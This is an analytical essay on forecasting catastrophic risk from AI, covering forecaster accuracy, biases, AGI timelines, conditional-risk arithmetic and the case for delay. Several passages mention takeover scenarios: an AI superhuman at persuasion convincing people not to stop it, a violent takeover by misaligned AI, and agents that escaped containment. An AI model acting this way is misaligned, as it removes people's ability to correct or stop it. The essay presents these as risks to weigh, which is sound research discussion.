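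Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked more recent forecasts, including his own, and found that he had expected faster AI progress than most forecasters but had still underestimated it. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

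The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof.

Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Events they predicted would happen within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. AI can therefore beat forecasts on tests by a wide margin without changing the world much faster than forecasters expect.

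### From capabilities to risk

Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its danger, because faster progress could bring dangerous systems sooner and leave people less time to prepare. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe was much more likely if progress was rapid.

But the risk depends on more than capability. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument already gave an 80% chance that the systems he worries about would be feasible by 2070. If they became certain of this and changed nothing else, their estimate of the risk would rise by only a quarter. They mainly doubted its later steps, and AI's success at the mathematics olympiad is little evidence about those steps.

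Surprising progress in AI can even be a reason to lower an estimate. Someone who expected AI to have killed millions of people by the time it could win an olympiad gold medal overestimated the danger at that level of ability.

The tournament offers a more direct test of whether people's understanding of AI is related to how worried they are. If it is, forecasters who were more accurate on the short-term questions should have tended to give higher, or lower, estimates of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero. This is weak evidence, since only 38 questions had answers and most weren't about AI, but it gives no reason to trust one side over the other based on their forecasting records.

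Superforecasters' usual skill may not carry over to forecasting extinction. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the research programme that identified superforecasters was meant to help intelligence analysts, not to assess extreme risks. It used questions whose answers would soon be known, and it aimed to predict events correctly without raising many false alarms, whereas people who want warning of a disaster may accept many more. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, likewise say that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly. Karger and Tetlock then helped run the 2022 tournament, which tried to deal with some of these problems.

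### Selection and incentives

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect inflated estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief gives them reason to think the change might be terrible. Among people who work on AI safety, stating a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Many forecasters also belong to communities that worry about existential risk, so worry about AI may have drawn some of them to forecasting.

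Estimates can serve purposes besides forecasting. Harford suggests that people make predictions to get attention or build a reputation, and that talk of doom distracts from dangers such as nuclear war. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people, warnings about AI might partly be a marketing strategy. A company that warns its product is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares AI company staff trading extinction probabilities to students talking late at night in a dormitory.

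Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low. They say that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI, and that they find those reasons less persuasive. That may be fair in a debate about restrictions, but anyone who wants to know the risk has to consider biases in both directions.

AI companies and their staff can make a lot of money if development continues, which gives them a reason to believe it is safe enough. Véliz suspects that many executives overestimate how well their fortunes and bunkers would protect them. Superforecasters may instead give too little weight to sudden change, because assuming that nothing will change works well on many of the short-term questions they are good at.

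Reputation can also push estimates down. Someone who gives a high chance of extinction within ten years will look foolish if everyone survives, but if extinction happens, no one will be left to criticise those who gave a low chance. Public sceptics risk even less if they avoid dates and numbers. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker, a psychologist, of doubting further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, even as each new model overcame limits he had pointed to.

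These biases don't cancel out neatly, and nobody has measured them. A person's motive doesn't show that their estimate is wrong. Hubinger works for a company that profits from AI and also leads research that matters more if AI is dangerous, so you could use his position to argue that his figure is too low or too high.

### Testing AI forecasters on harder questions

AI forecasters don't have careers to protect, although the human writing they learn from may pass on human biases. They have also become very good at forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by someone who works with an AI forecasting company, warns that such contests are more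 like exhibition matches than strict comparisons with humans.

AI forecasting systems have proved themselves mainly on questions that resolve within months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute want to test whether AI can also make conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a catastrophe if governments pause AI development. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and it is now preparing a new test. The AI forecasting company Cassi told Alexander that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them (*Open Thread 461*), but sales don't show that the forecasts are accurate.

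Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead policymakers, because it doesn't show what a policy causes. Suppose there is an even chance that the coming years will be frightening or calm, and that a pause halves the risk in either case:

| Kind of future | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Calm | 10% | 1% | 2% |

A pause halves the risk, but the average risk is still higher in futures with a pause (about 9%) than in futures without one (about 4%), because governments mostly pause when things are already going badly. A forecaster who compared only the two averages would wrongly advise against pausing.

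A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor raised a related problem. You can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. With AI, it is hard to imagine a future in which nobody works on safety, because companies need products they can control. So it is unclear what most p(doom) figures assume about efforts to prevent the disaster.

The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to measure the change's effect. They can compare the results with an AI's forecast. The real world is much harder to predict than Freeciv, but Alexander thinks the game could show how much accuracy AI forecasters lose when they move from ordinary questions to causal ones.

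Long-range forecasts are harder to test because researchers have to wait for the answers. The next set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute will then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years also did well over shorter periods, and whether they have different views on existential risk.

Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. An AI forecaster could therefore predict elections very well and still expect AGI later than it arrives.

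## How the arrival date of AGI changes the estimate

A forecaster who expects AGI too late will usually underestimate the risk for the next few years, even if they are right about how dangerous AGI would be. The risk by a given deadline depends on when AGI is likely to arrive and on the conditional risk, which here means the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe if it arrives in a particular year. Write P(*t*) for the probability that AGI arrives in year *t*, and r(*t*) for the conditional risk if it does. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker AI, the risk by a deadline *T* is

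risk by *T* = the sum of P(*t*) × r(*t*) over every year *t* up to *T*

Suppose Maya and Tom both give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. Both also put the conditional risk at 20% if it arrives by 2035 and 10% if it arrives later. They disagree only about the date:

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2035 | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI from 2036 to 2100 | 30% | 70% |
| Risk by 2035 | 10% | 2% |
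| Risk by 2100 | 13% | 9% |

Maya's estimate of the risk by 2035 is five times Tom's, but her estimate for 2100 is less than one and a half times his. Their estimates for 2100 differ only because they think early AGI is more dangerous. If the conditional risk were 10% whenever AGI arrived, both would put the risk by 2100 at 8%, though Maya's estimate for 2035 would still be 5% and Tom's 1%.

### The gap between AGI and a catastrophe

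The formula assumes that any catastrophe happens as soon as AGI arrives. If every catastrophe came ten years after AGI, Maya and Tom would both put the risk by 2035 at zero, because nobody had built AGI by 2025, but their figures for 2100 would hardly change.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the time between the arrival of AGI and what he calls the point of no return. After that point, people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years, 50% less than ten and 75% less than fifty. He thinks the AI would probably have to be superhuman and in wide use to reach that point, and regulation could delay wide use for a long time.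 An AI that was superhuman at persuasion might get there sooner by convincing people not to stop it.

Alexander gives AGI more than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2037. If the length of the gap between AGI and the point of no return doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, his figures imply at least a 19% chance of passing that point by the same date. Even after that point, a catastrophe would require an AI that wanted to do harm.

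LEAP's experts also seem to expect a long gap, since even in their rapid scenario they put nine-tenths of this century's risk after 2030.

People who warn about the next few years often have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, distinguishes the time until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AI systems are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. After the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others gradual disempowerment.

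### Whether AGI would be more dangerous if it came early

The usual argument that early AGI would be more dangerous is that researchers would have had less time to learn how to control it. thezvi hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. The July attack on Hugging Face somewhat supports this argument, because OpenAI failed to contain agents much weaker than the systems Christiano worries about.

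If AGI arrives early, governments will also have less time to prepare. Some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that if they are right, governments would have to do much of their preparation far faster than planned, or they might not be ready in time. For example, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outside researchers can examine leading AI companies only as far as company policies allow, and rules on auditing are developing slowly.

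Competition might make companies take more risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in an interview that the heads of AI companies fear a rival could become a dictator by reaching AGI first (Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*). A company that believes this has a strong reason not to slow down for safety.

On the other hand, an AGI that took control in 2028 would probably depend on human workers for longer than one that did so in 2050, because fewer robots would be available to replace them. This dependence would protect humans, but it could be brief. In an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Lifland explained that he had shortened his forecast of the time from automated coding to much more capable AI, mainly because he expects AI to automate hardware production and the wider economy too.

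An early AGI would also probably resemble today's language models. That would help if Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that agents built around language models are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning. The resemblance would help less if the early AGI quickly designed its successors and, as thezvi expects, repeated rounds of automated research produced increasingly misaligned systems.

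Finally, few companies could build AGI in the next couple of years. Three companies can agree on safety rules more easily than thirty, and inspectors would have fewer data centres to watch. But Kokotajlo's account of how much the leaders distrust one another suggests that even three might not agree.

The conditional risk also depends on why AGI came early. If steady progress produced it, people might have years to study AGI before anyone built a superintelligence. If it came early because AI systems sped up AI research, the same speed-up would probably bring superintelligence soon afterwards. Cotra expects systems that emerge from such a feedback loop to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". AGI that arrived in 2029 and improved slowly might therefore be safer than AGI that arrived in 2040 and improved very fast.

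### Estimates that separate the date from the danger

Few forecasters have given separate figures for when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it would be. Eleven members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, did so in 2022:

| Question | Combined estimate | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% |

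These forecasters disagreed much more about the danger of AGI than about whether it would arrive this century. The highest conditional risk was about 25 times the lowest, while the highest probability of AGI by 2100 was less than twice the lowest. If the 38% conditional risk also holds for AGI within 20 years, the risk from AGI arriving in that period is about 12% (0.32 × 0.38).

Many of the group's members had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The five who had not been heavily involved in it before joining the group gave a combined conditional risk of 23%, which is lower than 38% but still far above what most superforecasters would say.

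The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. When they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by then, their estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to over 1.5%. Doubts about the date therefore explain part of their low estimate. But the higher estimate is still far below Samotsvety's figures. Part of that gap exists because Samotsvety estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, but much of it probably reflects a disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be.

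Neither group estimated the risk separately for early and late AGI, so we can't tell from their answers which they considered worse. The AI models behind AIRO came a little closer to giving such estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to forecast the top score on an index of AI capabilities six months ahead, then to assume the score would land at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts. Under that assumption, their estimated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

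That increase combines the two parts of the formula. Faster progress makes it more likely that dangerous systems will exist by 2030, and it might also make those systems harder to control. To separate the two effects, the institute would have to ask about the risk if AGI arrived in 2028 and the risk if it arrived in 2040, counting the same number of years after arrival in each case.

Ryan Greenblatt understood Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, to put the chance that misaligned AGI would kill everyone by 2032 at about one in a million. To find out how much of this depended on timing, Greenblatt asked whether the estimate was so low because AGI would not arrive by 2032, because systems much smarter than humans would not arrive by then, because misalignment would not be bad enough to cause a takeover, or because a takeover would leave survivors. He also asked how likely Achiam thought a violent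 takeover by misaligned AI would be if AGI did arrive by 2032.

Doubt that AGI will arrive soon can hardly justify an estimate of one in a million by itself. Suppose someone gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2032, then a 10% chance that much smarter systems follow in time, a 1% chance that those systems take over, and a 10% chance that everyone dies as a result. Multiplying these gives one in a million. Raising only the chance of AGI, to 50%, gives one in 20,000, which is still very low. Anyone who accepts that AGI could easily arrive by 2032 but keeps an estimate near one in a million must be extremely confident that the later steps won't all happen.

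### When forecasters expect AGI

In November 2026, several well-known forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved to much earlier dates. On 5 November, METR published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that AI development there was about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, and said they would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones reports that the estimate relies on scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

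Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up research more than they had expected at this point in *AI 2027*, their scenario of a rapid takeoff. All of them now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. This is a system so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

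The group's earlier forecasts show how much such dates depend on a few uncertain inputs. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write software, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the AI Futures Project described a simple way to estimate this date from three of Kokotajlo's guesses: that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that automation is complete when they are 20 times as fast. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unassisted speed, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

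If programmers were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, the same method would give September 2027. If they were only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as a rough lower bound, it would give spring 2030. The group got similar dates from AI companies' revenue and from the length of tasks AI can complete. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their views.

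Naam thinks, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that such forecasts rely too heavily on tests. Tests tend to contain well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, whereas research inside a company is messy. Naam points to data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. METR's estimate for Anthropic also comes from well-specified tests, so it may have the same weakness. Naam used little Anthropic data because Anthropic had not published comparable figures.

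Even some people who expect rapid progress think others have overreacted. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says that anyone who needed METR's report to believe what AI companies were already saying should have revised their views months earlier. People have disagreed for longer about what automated AI research would lead to. METR (2025) noted that some expect it to transform the economy, while others doubt its effects would be so dramatic.

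Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also moved his forecast earlier. He said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in autumn 2026 that it might arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his public statements may not reflect only what he expects.

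Other groups expect AGI later. In July 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date by which respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, and then to 2042. In spring 2026, the median expert on LEAP's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if so. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

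Different definitions explain some of this spread. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### What these dates imply for near-term risk

The next table applies a conditional risk of 10% to each forecast and assumes that any catastrophe follows at once:

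| Forecast | Chance of AGI, as each defines it | Risk by that date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 | 3.5–6.5% |
| Alexander | 25% by 2027 | 2.5% |
| Alexander | 50% by 2034 | 5% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | 50% by October 2032 | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | 5% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | About 40% by 2050 | 4% |

The two risk estimates look similar because they cover periods with different end dates. If LEAP's 40% were spread evenly over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, each year would account for less than two percentage points, and the risk before 2028 would be under 0.2%. Lifland and colleagues' figures imply a risk at least 20 times as high over the same period.

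The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date. The chance of AGI before 2028 is then 35%, and the risk in the table would be 3.5%.

The risk of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives can matter as much as the arrival date. Kokotajlo said that superintelligence had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2029 and that the present path had about a 70% chance of ending in a catastrophe such as extinction (Sözcü). If the 70% applies to superintelligence that arrives by 2029, the risk from such an arrival is 50% × 70%, or 35%. Someone with the same timeline who put the risk of catastrophe after arrival at 10% would estimate 5%.

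Say AI able to automate all white-collar work has at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, and AIRO is right that the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 is 0.47%. Then, if such AI does arrive before 2028, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is at most about 1.3%. Anyone who accepts both forecasts has to believe either that this kind of AI is fairly safe or that the danger comes after 2030.

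The same method can be used to compare Hubinger's estimate with Christiano's. Christiano's 2023 figures imply at most a 20% chance of extinction within ten years of powerful AI. On those figures, Hubinger's 10% within a decade would require at least a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives early enough for the deaths to happen before September 2036. Christiano himself seems to have come to expect powerful AI soon. In November 2026, he said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that killed very large numbers of people or overthrew the government. Mother Jones describes expecting an overthrow that soon as an outlier view, even among people who worry about existential risk from AI.

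### What a delay would change

Delaying AGI lowers the risk of doom by a given date if AGI would otherwise have arrived by then. It lowers the total risk only if AGI becomes safer in the meantime or never arrives. If a delay moved all the probability Maya gives to AGI arriving by 2035 into the years from 2036 to 2100, when her conditional risk is lower, at 10%, her risk by 2100 would fall from 13% to 8%. If the delay did not make AGI safer, her risk would stay at 13%.

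Proposals for delay therefore usually include a plan for the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the pace of progress. Kokotajlo's group wants governments to postpone superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040, and to open AI training and data centres to outside scrutiny. If only the most careful companies slowed down, the conditional risk could even rise, because a less careful company might reach AGI first.

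Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for a shorter delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because all of these people will eventually die if nothing changes. In his models, safety improves with time, but people lose years of life while they wait. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that in many cases the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly.

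Delaying superintelligence could make it safer, but people would die in the meantime. Roughly 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of humanity. Suppose superintelligence would either save everyone alive when it arrived or kill them all, and that the risk of it killing them is 20% today. Waiting a year would save more of the people now alive only if it cut the risk to below about 19.4%. Delay would remain worthwhile for as long as safety research lowered the risk by a percentage point a year, but not once progress slowed to a tenth of that. Pausing after AGI exists could make sense if researchers learned much more from studying a real system than from preparing for one.

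The answer changes if future generations count, because extinction would also prevent their lives. A year's delay could then be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by far less than 0.6 points. Bostrom leaves this question out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and says in the forum version that choosing the best date overall would require considering factors the paper doesn't cover. Häggström, who is 58 and thinks an AI catastrophe might kill him before he turns 65, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.
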